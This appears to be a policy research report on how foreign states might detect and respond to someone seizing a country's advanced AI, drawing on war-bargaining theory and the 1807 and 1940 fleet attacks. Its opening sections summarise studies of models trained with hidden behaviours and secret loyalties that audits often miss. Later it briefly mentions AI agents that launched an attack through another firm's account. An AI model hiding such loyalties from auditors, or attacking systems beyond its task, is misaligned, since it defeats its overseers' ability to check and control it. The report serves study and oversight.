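Outsiders who suspect that someone has tampered with an AI could ask for an alignment audit, in which auditors look for aims or behaviour that the developer did not intend or has not disclosed. In a black-box audit, the auditors can only give the model inputs and study its outputs, while a white-box audit also lets them examine its internal workings.

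Researchers test these methods by training models to have hidden behaviours and seeing whether auditors can find them. *AuditBench* (2026) describes trials in which an AI investigator examined such models and made ten guesses about each one's hidden behaviour. A trial counted as a success if any guess was right. Even under this generous rule, the average success rate was 51 per cent for the group of models that was easiest to audit and 22 per cent for the hardest. Tools that examine a model's internals did worse than the best tools that use only its inputs and outputs, so access to the internals is only useful if auditors have good ways of interpreting what they find.

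Black-box auditors do best when a model's output mentions the behavior they are looking for. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in medical models. It found racial bias most often and age bias least often. Its success had a 0.79 correlation with how often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. A model trained to serve someone secretly would presumably reveal less. Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits missed narrow secret loyalties unless the auditor knew whom the model served. Knowing only what triggered the loyal behavior did not improve the results.

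Finding a hidden loyalty in a model is good evidence that someone has tampered with it, but may not show who did it or whether that person is now in control. A search that finds none is much weaker evidence that the model is intact. Banerjee and Aarne accept that certainty about a model's integrity may never be possible, so they also want systems that monitor models in use and block harmful actions.

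A captor also may not need to alter the model. If it already obeys whoever has the passwords, auditors could examine it thoroughly and correctly report that nothing is wrong with it. To detect the seizure, they would have to investigate the organisation as well.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of this broader kind. Auditors would see the model's internals, how the company trains its models and allocates its computing power, and its governance records. They would also interview staff. This is much closer to what an outsider needs, because it could reveal who gives the orders and whose project is using the chips.

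The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to current best practice, the second is a near-term goal for leading developers, and the top two are not yet feasible. Only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company they are auditing, which is what an outsider would worry about after a seizure. A captor could show foreign auditors an untouched copy of the model, the old organisation chart and some frightened engineers.

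Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want continuous monitoring as well as periodic audits. These would help outsiders most if they began before any trouble, because auditors who knew how a project normally worked would be more likely to notice a change. A sudden end to the auditors' access would be a warning but not proof, since a lawful government might also expel foreign auditors if it feared spies.

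### When a ruler takes personal charge

Outsiders might know exactly who controls an AI and still not know whether that person is entitled to it. Suppose a president moves the country's leading AI project into his own office by decree, replaces the director and limits access to a few officials.

The decree could be a sensible reform, perhaps because several agencies had been quarrelling over the project and none took responsibility for its safety. It could also be an emergency measure after the discovery of foreign spies, or the start of a coup. The wording might be the same in each case, and even the president may not yet know which it is.

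Some details would help to distinguish these possibilities. A measure that expires unless the legislature renews it is less worrying than a permanent one. It is also reassuring if courts can review the decree, if a second official must approve changes to the model, and if the dismissed director remains free to speak. But a president planning a coup could accept all these conditions at first and ignore them later, and a well-meaning president might postpone them in a real emergency. Outsiders would learn more by watching over time whether he kept to the limits than from his announcement of them.

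Domestic lawyers need time as well. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, American courts took six and seven months to rule on whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully, and the appeal judges still disagreed with one another. The courts had the documents and knew the law, but a foreign government would have only intelligence reports, and probably strong feelings about the president concerned. Whether it sees a reform or a coup may depend on whether he is an ally or an enemy. Formal recognition of a new government would not settle the matter either, because states have political reasons to grant or withhold it.

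### What an alarm is worth

Outsiders could combine all these signs into a warning system, but even a fairly good one would produce many false alarms if seizures are rare.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a seizure in a particular month is 2 per cent, and the system raises an alarm in 80 per cent of months with a seizure and 5 per cent of months without one.

Imagine 1,000 such months. There would be 20 seizures, and the system would catch 16 of them. In the other 980 months it would raise 49 false alarms. That makes 65 alarms in all, of which only 16 are real, so an alarm means about a 25 per cent chance of a seizure. As a formula:

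P(seizure given an alarm) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.065 ≈ 0.25

When the alarm goes off, the chance of a seizure is about twelve times what it was before. That is plenty of reason to investigate, but a seizure is still less likely than not. The 80 per cent figure is the share of seizures that the alarm catches, not the chance that an alarm is right.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate fell to 1 per cent, an alarm would mean about a 62 per cent chance of a seizure. During a political crisis, though, troops move and officials lose their jobs for many reasons, so false alarms would become more common just as seizures became more likely. With a 10 per cent prior chance of a seizure and a 20 per cent false-alarm rate, an alarm would mean only about a 31 per cent chance.

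In the original example, if a second, independent system with the same accuracy also raised the alarm, the chance that a seizure had happened would rise from 25 to about 84 per cent. But two intelligence agencies that have heard the same rumour from the same official do not have independent evidence, and they may not realise it.

If the system raised no alarm, the estimated chance of a seizure would fall from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. But the seizures it misses are likely to be the ones that are hardest to see. The detection rate for an insider who leaves no outward signs may be close to zero, in which case the lack of an alarm would be almost no evidence against that kind of seizure.

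The calculation also leaves out harm. If the outsider thinks half of all captors would be hostile, a 25 per cent chance of a seizure becomes roughly a 12 per cent chance of a hostile captor. Nobody has the data to estimate that fraction, or any of the others, for a real country. The example is useful mainly for identifying which numbers analysts would have to guess.

### Planting a false alarm

So far the false alarms have been accidents. A rival that wanted an outsider to attack the AI's owner could create one deliberately.

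The easiest way to fake a seizure would be to forge a leak, perhaps an order from a general telling engineers to surrender their passwords. A more ambitious rival could hack into the AI project and briefly lock out its executives, so that they appeared to have lost control. It could also launch an attack through the project's computers, so that the project appeared responsible. Something similar happened by accident in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI's agents launched an attack through another company's customer account, and the trail first led to someone uninvolved.

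If such tricks raised the false-alarm rate in the example from 5 to 15 per cent, an alarm would mean only about a 10 per cent chance of a seizure. The real chance may be even lower, because a rival would wait until the outsider was already nervous and then plant whatever evidence the outsider's analysts were known to trust.

A rival could also exploit an outsider's mistake. If the outsider misread an ordinary military exercise near a data centre as a seizure, the rival might pass on selected intelligence that seemed to confirm that impression. Inside the country, a dismissed executive could describe his removal as a coup in the hope of foreign support, and a head of state could invent a plot to justify taking over the AI himself.

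Outsiders can partly protect themselves against false reports of a seizure by asking where each report came from and who would benefit if they believed it. But too much suspicion would help someone who really had seized the AI. He could stage a few false alarms beforehand to tire foreign governments of them, then dismiss evidence of the actual seizure as another forgery.

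## When would fear of a seizure make striking first rational?

An outsider that fears a seizure has good reason to strike first only if whoever seized the AI would be far worse than its lawful controller, the strike would probably work, and the risk of starting a major war is very small. It must also expect to do worse by waiting for clearer evidence. "Rational" here means only that a strike would serve the outsider's interests better than the alternatives, so a rational attack could still be illegal or wrong.

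Few outsiders are likely to meet all these conditions, since a country with very dangerous AI will probably have strong armed forces too. But governments have started wars to prevent dangers that were still years away, and political scientists have a well-developed theory of why, though it needs some changes to apply to a seizure.

### Why governments fight when a deal would suit both

War destroys lives and property that both sides value, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gave two main explanations for why they sometimes fail to. The first is private information. Governments know more about their own strength and determination than their rivals do, and they have good reasons to bluff. The second is the commitment problem, in which both governments would accept a bargain but at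 least one cannot trust the other to keep it, because no authority above states can enforce their promises.

Fearon used the commitment problem to explain preventive war. A declining state may attack a rising one even though the rising state is willing to make concessions to avoid war. The most important concession would be a promise to behave moderately once it is stronger, which nobody could then enforce.

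Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed why the speed of the change matters. In Powell's model, two sides are dividing a stream of benefits and cannot commit to any future division. Either can use force to lock in a share, but force destroys some of the benefits, and the balance of power shifts over time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that states A and B dispute a resource that yields 100 units of benefit a year for two years. If they fight in the first year, the winner keeps the resource for both years. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and each side would lose 15 units by fighting, so A can expect 0.6 × 200 − 15 = 105 units from a war. But B is about to become much stronger. In the second year A would have only a 10 per cent chance of winning and could expect 0.1 × 100 − 15 = −5 units from a war, so it would not fight then, whatever B did.

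B can offer A everything the resource yields in the first year, but that is only 100. To match what A could get by fighting, B must also promise something from the second year, perhaps 20. A would then receive 120 and B would keep 80, which is better than the 65 B could expect from a war. Both sides prefer this deal, but A knows that B will have no reason to hand over the 20 in the second year, so A attacks in the first.

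If B were growing more slowly, A might still have a 50 per cent chance of winning in the second year. A war would then be worth 35 to A, and B would still have to offer A about that much to avoid war. Peace could be worth up to 135 to A and would not depend on anyone's honesty. But when the shift is large and fast enough, Powell writes, "the once-weak bargainer is certain to want to renege".

Powell finds the same mechanism in preemptive attacks and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. An advanced AI would be one of those things, because whoever controls it will be stronger in every later negotiation.

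### Promises that do not bind a captor

In the story of A and B, the same state makes the promise and breaks it, whereas in a seizure these are different people. A government may sincerely promise not to use its AI against its neighbours and keep its word for years, but a general who storms the data centre has made no such promise.

Outsiders therefore gain less from establishing that the lawful controller is sincere. A long record of keeping treaties is evidence about the people who kept them, not about someone who might seize the AI from them. Even a perfect lie detector, which some people hope AI will help to produce, could not reveal the intentions of a captor nobody has identified yet.

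Penalties are also less useful against a captor. A lawful government may keep a treaty because the country would lose trade and allies by breaking it. A captor may already expect sanctions for the way he took power, and may care much less about the country's economy than about staying alive.

In one respect, a possible seizure is easier to tolerate than a rising rival, because it may never happen. Powell's rising state is sure to break its promise if the shift in power is large enough. If the chance of a seizure is small, the lawful controller may be able to compensate for the risk with fairly modest concessions, such as a share of the economic benefits or a look at how it guards the system.

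Private information could spoil even this bargain. A government knows more than foreigners do about the loyalty of its officers and engineers, though it may overestimate how much it knows. Admitting that its control is weak may encourage foreign attackers and domestic plotters. It therefore has a reason to claim that the AI is secure whether or not it is, and outsiders have a reason to discount the claim.

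Scott Wolford's *Incumbents, Successors, and Crisis Bargaining* (2012) treats turnover in office as a commitment problem, because a leader who makes a bargain cannot be sure that the next leader will keep it. An ordinary successor at least inherits the state's treaties and officials who expect him to observe them, whereas someone who seized the state's AI might discard the treaties and dismiss the officials.

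In *Revolution and War* (1996), a study of more violent changes, Stephen Walt argues that revolutions make war more likely largely because they make threats hard to judge. Foreign governments fear that the revolution will spread, but they also expect a country in disorder to be easy to defeat. The new rulers, meanwhile, suspect foreigners of planning to restore the old regime. A captor could seem frightening and weak in much the same way in his first days, because nobody would know his aims and he might not yet have the passwords. Outsiders would be most tempted to attack him then, when they knew least about him.

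Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), focus on whether a state can see its rival arming. A state that would notice can deter the rival by threatening to attack, and there is no war. But if the rival could arm in secret, the state may attack on suspicion alone and hit a country that was not arming. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. They also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to wage it against a country that is not arming.

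A government would find it harder to show that it hasn't lost its AI than to show that it isn't arming in secret. It can open its factories to inspectors, but it may not know itself whether someone has copied the AI's weights.

### How much worse would the captor be?

A seizure gives an outsider a new reason to attack only to the extent that the captor is worse than the people he replaces. Let L be the loss that the outsider expects from the AI under its lawful controller, C the loss it expects under a captor, and p the chance of a seizure. If it leaves the AI alone, its expected loss is:

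L + p × (C − L)

The second part is what the possibility of a seizure adds.

Suppose the outsider expects to lose 900 under the lawful controller and 1,000 under a captor, and puts the chance of a seizure at 9.6 per cent. The risk of a seizure then adds only 9.6 to an expected loss of 900. An outsider this afraid of the lawful controller would have a motive to attack even if a seizure were impossible. Hendrycks and colleagues take roughly this position in their work on mutual assured AI malfunction.

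If the outsider expects to lose nothing under the lawful controller and 1,000 under a captor, the same chance of seizure adds 96 to its expected loss, which could change its decision. If the captor would be no worse than the lawful controller, the chance of seizure adds nothing, however alarming a seizure might look.

L could also be negative. The outsider may benefit from the AI as it is, perhaps by buying medicines it helped design, and a strike would destroy those benefits.

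A captor might be worse than the old government even if he wanted the same things. He has more enemies and less time, so he may use the AI in ways a secure government would avoid, or lose control of it. But a captor who is busy fighting his own countrymen may leave foreigners alone for a while.

The chance of a seizure (p) and the harm it would do (C) are probably connected. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an AI powerful enough to give a state a decisive military advantage abroad would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home. If this is right, ambitious insiders have the most reason to seize the very systems that outsiders have most reason to fear, so an outsider should not assume that p stays the same as C rises.

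C may also be smaller than it seems. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on the dangers of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks. One contributor, Fearon, doubts that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost at once, without a realistic rehearsal. A perfect defence looks no easier, since a desperate state could smuggle in a bomb. Fearon therefore thinks that the prospect of a rival reaching AGI first does not justify a preemptive attack.

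This should reassure nuclear-armed outsiders more than others, because a general with a captured AI could not invade them any more safely than his government could have. But Fearon worries more about AGI helping individuals and small groups to make biological weapons or turn a society against itself. A captor with a few hundred followers may be more like such a group than like a government. If he has only copied the weights and fled, a state he attacks may not know where to aim a retaliatory missile.

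Fearon also argues that if AI really did give its owner almost unlimited power, a state would have little reason to race for it, because no safeguard could be strong enough for people to trust even their own leaders with it. He cites Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups in support.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An outsider would lose nothing if a rival's AI stayed under its lawful controller, so L is zero, but it would lose 100 if a hostile captor took over. It estimates the chance of such a seizure at 2 per cent a year and is looking five years ahead. The chance of a seizure in that time is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent.

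The outsider could strike now. This would cost it 20 in retaliation, lost trade and damaged reputation, and would have a 70 per cent chance of removing the danger. If the strike failed, the chance of a seizure would remain as before:

20 + 0.30 × 0.096 × 100 = 22.9

It could decide never to act, and simply accept the risk:

0.096 × 100 = 9.6

Or it could wait and watch. If a seizure took place, it would have a 60 per cent chance of noticing in time to respond. A strike at that point would cost 25, because the captor would be on his guard, and would work only half the time:

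0.096 × [0.60 × (25 + 0.50 × 100) + 0.40 × 100] = 8.2

Waiting has the lowest expected loss because in nine cases out of ten the outsider never has to strike. This holds even though a later strike would itself bring a larger loss and be less likely to succeed. Striking now has by far the highest expected loss, because the outsider would accept a certain loss of 20 to avoid one that probably won't occur.

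If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the order changes. The table shows the expected losses. Its last column adds a 10 per cent chance that any strike, early or late, starts a war with a further loss of 1,000.

| Choice | Captor would cost 100 | Captor would cost 1,000 | Captor would cost 1,000, and a strike may start a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 22.9 | 48.8 | 148.8 |
| Never act | 9.6 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
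| Wait, and strike after a seizure | 8.2 | 68.7 | 74.5 |

If there were no risk of war, striking now would be better than never acting once the harm from a captor exceeded about 300, and better than waiting once it exceeded about 480. So an early strike can be rational even if a seizure is unlikely, provided the captor would do enough harm.

The risk of war reverses this result. A war would do as much harm as the captor, and a strike would be about as likely to start a war as the captor was to appear. Striking would therefore replace one risk with another about as bad, and add a loss of 20. Waiting is better if the risk of war is above about 2 per cent. At the assumed 10 per cent, the captor would have to do nearly three times as much harm as the war before an early strike was worthwhile.

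The results also depend on the estimated chance of seizure. If the outsider puts the yearly chance at 10 per cent instead of 2, the chance over five years is about 41 per cent. If there is no risk of war, an early strike then looks slightly better than waiting even against a captor who would cause a loss of only 100, with an expected loss of 32.3 compared with 34.8. Two intelligence agencies could easily disagree by that much about a foreign army's loyalty, and neither would have the data to prove the other wrong.

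An attack is easier to justify when the attacker loses less by launching it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the essays on the AGI race, notes that a low chance of success does little to deter an attacker who has almost nothing to lose by trying. If an anonymous cyberattack carried a loss of 1 and worked one time in five, the expected loss in the original example would be 8.7, lower than from never acting but slightly higher than from waiting.

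The calculations so far assume that an outsider who waits strikes only after a real seizure. In the earlier example of a warning system, however, an alarm meant only about a 25 per cent chance that a seizure had happened, so an outsider that struck at every alarm would make about three mistaken attacks for each justified one. If the captor would cause a loss of 100, and the risk of war is left out, these mistakes raise the expected loss from waiting to 12.5, and the outsider would do better never to act. If the captor would cause a loss of 1,000, and the risk of war is included, striking at every alarm and never acting have the same expected loss. These figures ignore the possibility that a mistaken strike happens to prevent a later seizure, but waiting is still valuable mainly because it gives the outsider time to check whether an alarm is real.

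### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that a failed strike leaves the chance of a seizure unchanged, but in practice a failed strike might raise that chance considerably. Foreign missiles would make the lawful government look weak, and officers could claim that the emergency required them to take charge. The government might also hand the AI to the army for protection, which could give a disloyal general the access he had lacked.

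If a failed strike raised the five-year chance of a seizure from 9.6 to 30 per cent, the expected loss from striking would rise from 48.8 to 110, which is worse than never acting. Even a rise to about 17 per cent would make waiting better than striking. These figures assume that the captor would cause a loss of 1,000 and that the strike would not start a war. An outsider that attacks because a government's hold on its AI is weak does so when a failed strike is most likely to raise the chance of a seizure.

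The effect of a successful strike may not last, either. Engineers can rebuild a data centre, particularly if they still have a copy of the weights, and they would know to hide the new one better. If the country had a working system again after two years, the outsider would face three more years of risk, and the expected loss from striking would be about 90 instead of 48.8.

If the lawful controller expected a foreign attack, it might copy the AI to more sites and let local commanders operate it when they lost contact with the capital. This would make the system harder for foreigners to destroy but give more people the means to seize it. An outsider that noticed the change might fear a seizure more and strike sooner.

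Two rival states could easily have this fear about each other. Each might have an advanced AI, some officers it did not entirely trust, and missiles within range of the other's data centres. Each could worry about a coup in the other country, and also that the other, fearing the same, would attack. A government that expected an attack within days might launch its own first, even if nobody in either country was plotting a coup. Fearon thinks this sort of mutual fear, in a crisis or at the start of a war, is more likely to lead to a nuclear first strike than a leader's calm judgement that one would succeed.

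*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest version, both economies would grow most if the countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable.

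The outlook improves when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its makers intended, because these could make cooperation worthwhile. Seizure seems to belong on the same list. A government already wants to keep generals and executives from taking its AI, since it would be the first to suffer, and a rival that fears the same people may prefer to help that government rather than bomb it. This works only if both governments would agree on who was seizing the AI, which is doubtful when the suspect is the head of one of them.

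### How likely is a war over advanced AI?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, is the most direct assessment of whether states would go to war over AI. It covers the AGI race in general, so applying it to seizures is this report's inference. It examines what would follow politically if rapid technical progress continued, but does not predict whether it will.

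A state is most likely to attack preventively, they argue, when it expects a large shift in power to leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and believes that force could prevent this at an acceptable cost. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables they use:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how well the different preventive strategies would work
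- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including conflict in the form of extreme demands from a stronger rival

The first three correspond roughly to the harm, the success rate and the costs in the worked example. A seizure might change the fourth most. An outsider may believe that it can get along with the lawful controller indefinitely, and be equally sure that it will eventually fight a war with the general, even though the machines, the weapons they could design and the difficulty of bombing them would be the same under either.

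Burdette and Demelash find the danger of a first strike greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they think the change will be fast and the first country to reach it will stay ahead. Clark points out that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, states that are behind will feel they have time to catch up. A seizure could remove some of that time, because a shift in power that everyone expected to take ten years might seem to a neighbour to happen overnight.

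The study considers three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to war and concludes that the probability is low in absolute terms. It also finds that war is more likely to result from an attempt to preserve an AGI monopoly than from an attempt to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions, but its comparison covers all preventive attacks, not only wars.

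The four variables suggest an explanation for the second finding, which may seem surprising because the state about to fall behind has more to fear. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack a rival that is ahead, without knowing whether the rival's project will succeed or how much power it would bring. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and how much it would lose if others caught up. It may also have new weapons that make an attack easier and more likely to work.

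For seizures, this suggests that the leading country is the one to watch. A general who captured the world's only AGI would have a reason to attack anyone close to building another, and outsiders might therefore fear an attack soon after the seizure. But the lawful government would have had the same incentive while it held the monopoly, so the general is a new danger only if he would act on it and the government would not.

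The finding also applies to a seizure in a country that is catching up. The leading state would have the means to attack and would want to protect its monopoly even if there were no threat of a seizure. A rumour that extremists were about to capture its rival's AI would let it justify the strike on more respectable grounds than protecting a monopoly.

The theory of commitment problems also has a more pessimistic application. Countries keep treaties partly because others may respond to violations by cutting off trade or refusing to cooperate again. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would by definition be beyond such penalties, so everyone else would depend on its goodwill, whatever it had promised beforehand. Rivals might gladly share in the wealth that a superintelligent AI produced, but if they couldn't enforce such an arrangement, they could prefer to fight while they still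 had a chance. Uncertainty about how good a rival's algorithms are makes this problem worse.

If that argument is right, the captor of such an AI could do as he liked, so C would be enormous. But the lawful controller could do the same, so a rival that took the argument seriously would worry even without a coup. Fear of a seizure would matter separately only if the rival had good grounds to trust the present controller's restraint. It might have such grounds if the AI refused to help its own country subdue others, though a captor could try to retrain the AI.

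The pessimistic argument and Burdette and Demelash's estimate rely on much the same theory and differ mostly over whether its conditions will hold. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones so close together that none could reshape the world before the others caught up. They add that a country with a temporary lead would be unsure how large it was or how long it would last, and so would be less inclined to act drastically. If they are right, whoever seized the AI might badly frighten neighbouring countries without being able to conquer them.

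The low estimate seems better supported for a full-scale war between nuclear powers. Leaders can see that such a war would be ruinous, and Fearon gives good reasons to think that AI will not change this soon. The pessimistic case is stronger for smaller attacks. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a government might expect a limited strike on AI infrastructure to lead only to a limited war, and prefer that risk to permanent insecurity. Mueller also considers small or deniable attacks harder to deter than large ones, and warns that they can escalate. He mentions Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as a case where strategic desperation led a state into a disastrous attack.

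Burdette and Demelash's main remedy is to make AI infrastructure harder to attack by protecting data centres well and spreading them out so that no single site is essential. This should discourage a strike by lowering its chance of success. In a seizure, spare sites could help a lawful government keep control after losing one, but they could also let a captor survive an attack that would otherwise have stopped him.

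Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AGI will affect stability more than the actual rate of progress will, so he advises the leading country not to exaggerate what its AI will do for its armed forces. He adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American laboratory. A government with that doubt could become less afraid of the United States itself and more afraid that someone would seize the AGI.

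According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, influential people in China appear more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that shares this doubt has little reason to attack a rival's data centre, whoever controls it. The government might change its mind quickly if a faction seized the AI and began to use it effectively.

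## When have states attacked to keep weapons from changing hands?

Britain attacked Denmark in 1807 and France in 1940, and Israel attacked Syria in 2024, to keep weapons away from whoever might hold them next. Each attack reduced the danger the attacker feared, but it is hard to say whether any of them was necessary, because nobody can know what the next holder would have done with weapons it never got. The French case comes closest to a test, because most of the French fleet survived and the Germans later tried to take it.

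The comparison with a seized AI is loose. In 1807 and 1940 Britain feared that a foreign enemy would conquer or bully the fleet's owner, while in Syria the new holders of the weapons came from inside the country. But Britain's fear was that the fleets would change hands, and it was broadly content for Denmark and an independent France to keep them.

### Copenhagen, 1807

Denmark was neutral in the war between Britain and Napoleon's France. It had the world's fifth largest fleet, according to *From Commerce to Violence* (Simms and Peak, 2022), a history of the attack and the legal arguments over it. The fleet included about 20 ships of the line, the largest warships of the time. Denmark kept them mainly to protect Norway, which the Danish king also ruled, from Sweden.

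Britain had fought the Danes in 1801 over the rights of neutral shipping, but the two countries had got on well enough since 1803. *A Prelude to the British Bombardment of Copenhagen* explains that Danish neutrality suited the British because it kept open the Sound, the strait leading into the Baltic. Almost 6,000 merchant ships passed through it on their way to or from British ports in 1805, and the Royal Navy depended on the hemp, flax and iron they brought back.

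Britain feared that Napoleon would get the Danish fleet. In June 1807 he defeated Russia, Britain's main ally, and on 7 July he signed a peace treaty and a secret alliance with the tsar at Tilsit. French troops already held the German territory next to Denmark's southern border.

British ministers knew much less than they thought. Simms and Peak describe a stream of reports that they had little means of checking. The reports of a Franco-Russian alliance against Britain were essentially true, but the Danes were not preparing their fleet for action, as some reports claimed, and Napoleon was not planning to use it to invade Ireland. According to the historian Thomas Munch-Petersen, whose research the news report *Study: Napoleon duped the British* (2007) summarises, Napoleon may have started the Irish story himself, in which case the British acted partly on a false story he had planted.

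The best-known piece of intelligence came from the comte d'Antraigues, a French royalist exile living near London. On 21 July he wrote to the foreign secretary, George Canning, that a friend close to the tsar had heard Napoleon propose combining the Russian, Swedish and Danish fleets against Britain. Munch-Petersen (2013), in *The secret intelligence from Tilsit in 1807*, identifies the friend as Prince Troubetzkoi, one of the tsar's aides, and finds that other records contradict parts of the letter. D'Antraigues named as a witness a Russian count who had been badly wounded 20 days before the two emperors first met and had gone home. He also claimed that his friend had learned things from a French general who was in another city at the time.

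D'Antraigues had a motive for inventing things. He wanted permanent refuge in Britain and a rise in his British pension from £600 to £1,000 a year, and much of the letter is about his own prospects. He eventually got the pension. Munch-Petersen thinks he probably received some message from Tilsit, because he knew details that were not yet public, and that he then embellished it.

A dishonest source had given the British roughly the right idea. The treaties signed at Tilsit do not mention a naval league, but the secret alliance provided that if Britain had not made peace by 1 December, France and Russia would demand that Denmark, Portugal and Sweden close their ports to British ships and declare war on Britain.

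D'Antraigues's letter can't fully explain the attack on Copenhagen, because the government had issued the expedition's instructions on 19 July, two days before he wrote. Canning still told a colleague later that "we owe Copenhagen in a great degree to his intelligence". The letter may have strengthened ministers' resolve, and it certainly gave them something to cite in Parliament afterwards. Simms and Peak conclude that no single report led to the decision, and that some of the most reliable reports arrived after it was made.

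In August, a British envoy told the Danish government that it could hand over its fleet, which Britain would return after the war, or the British would take it. Britain also offered a fee of £100,000, according to History Today's *The Bombardment of Copenhagen*. The Danes had good reasons to refuse. Rasmussen explains in *When the Fleet was Stolen and the City burned down*, a pamphlet for Danish schools, that if they sided with Britain, the French would occupy the Danish mainland, and if they sided with France, the British navy would cut them off from Norway, which could not feed itself.

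Before Britain attacked, the Danes regarded France, which was also Britain's enemy, as the greater threat. They had stationed most of their army, 30,000 to 40,000 men, on the southern border to guard against it.

About 30,000 British troops surrounded Copenhagen in August. On 2 September they began bombarding the city, firing more than 6,000 shells and rockets over three nights. They deliberately targeted the population so that its suffering would force a surrender. The city surrendered on 7 September, and the British sailed away with about 15 battleships, 15 frigates and 30 smaller vessels.

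Historians used to put the number of dead at 2,000, though Simms and Peak cite a recent estimate of about 195. The fires and shells destroyed more than a thousand buildings. Denmark declared war on Britain, allied with France, and stayed in the war until 1814, when it lost Norway. Britain also lost some of its standing as the defender of small states against Napoleon, as opposition peers said in a formal protest. For more than a century, people used "to Copenhagen" to mean attacking a fleet without warning.

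The attack worked in narrow military terms. Britain's National Army Museum credits it with helping to secure the North Sea and the Baltic for British shipping. The Danes fought on with small gunboats, which could overwhelm a becalmed warship, but large British convoys passed through Danish waters throughout the war.

Whether the fear was justified is harder to judge. On 6 August, before the British had landed, Napoleon told the Danish envoy in Paris that Denmark must declare war on Britain or face war with France. So France did put pressure on Denmark, even sooner than the treaty required. But Napoleon did not ask for the fleet, which lay at Copenhagen, on an island that a French army could not reach without ships. Some Danish leaders had also talked of abandoning the mainland to defend the islands if the French invaded. Denmark's later alliance with France is not good evidence either way,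 because the Danes entered it after Britain had burned part of their capital.

In *Canning and the Danes, 1807*, Barnes calls the attack a major blunder and says most of Canning's biographers have been too impressed by him to recognise it. A defender of Canning could reply that Denmark might have given in to Napoleon without being conquered, and that if Britain had waited to be certain, ice or French guns might have closed the Sound.

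Portugal faced the same demands that autumn. Its court sailed for Brazil with the fleet, under British protection, before a French army occupied the country. Britain therefore kept the ships from Napoleon without a bombardment. This was easier than in Denmark because Portugal was an old ally whose court could move to Brazil, whereas the Danish crown prince would have had to abandon most of his subjects to the French.

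### Mers-el-Kébir, 1940

In June 1940 France was Britain's ally and had one of the world's most powerful navies. Then its army collapsed, and a new government under Marshal Philippe Pétain signed armistices with Germany and Italy. The French still held their ships, including a strong squadron at Mers-el-Kébir, a naval base in French Algeria.

Britain feared that Germany would get the French warships. The armistice required most of them to return to their peacetime ports and disarm under German or Italian supervision, and several of those ports were in German-occupied France. Hitler's government promised not to use the ships in the war, but by then the British had little reason to believe him.

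British leaders had a better promise from Admiral François Darlan, the head of the French navy, who had assured them that the fleet would never fall into German hands. On 24 June he secretly ordered his captains to prepare to sabotage their ships, and to scuttle them or take them to the United States if the enemy tried to seize them. The British doubted that he could keep his word. He now served in a government that depended on German goodwill, and Germany held well over a million French prisoners of war. He might change his mind or lose his job, or German troops might seize the ships before his crews could act. This was an example of the commitment problem, since Darlan's promise could not bind a successor or the Germans.

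On 3 July a British force under Admiral James Somerville arrived off Mers-el-Kébir with an ultimatum for the French commander, Admiral Marcel Gensoul. *Operation Catapult* lists four options. The French could join the British and keep fighting, sail to a British port with reduced crews and accept internment, take their ships to the West Indies or the United States for the rest of the war, or scuttle them within six hours. If Gensoul refused all four, Somerville was to destroy the squadron.

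These were better terms than the Danes had received, and the third option answered much of the French objection, because it would have kept the ships out of both sides' reach. But the negotiations went badly. According to Hull, a writer on military history, Gensoul at first refused to see the British officer who brought the terms, so the two sides argued in writing. In his first signal to his superiors, Gensoul reported only that he must sink his ships within six hours or face force, leaving out the American option. During the talks British aircraft dropped mines across the harbour entrance, which probably made the offers seem less friendly. Late in the afternoon London warned Somerville that French reinforcements were on their way and told him to settle matters quickly.

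The British opened fire shortly before six o'clock. The French ships were moored in harbour and could hardly manoeuvre, and the main bombardment lasted about nine minutes. *Legitimising violence in the British attack on the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir* (Varley, 2024) reports that the attack sank one battleship, damaged five other ships, killed 1,297 French servicemen and wounded 351. The *Strasbourg*, a modern battleship, escaped to Toulon.

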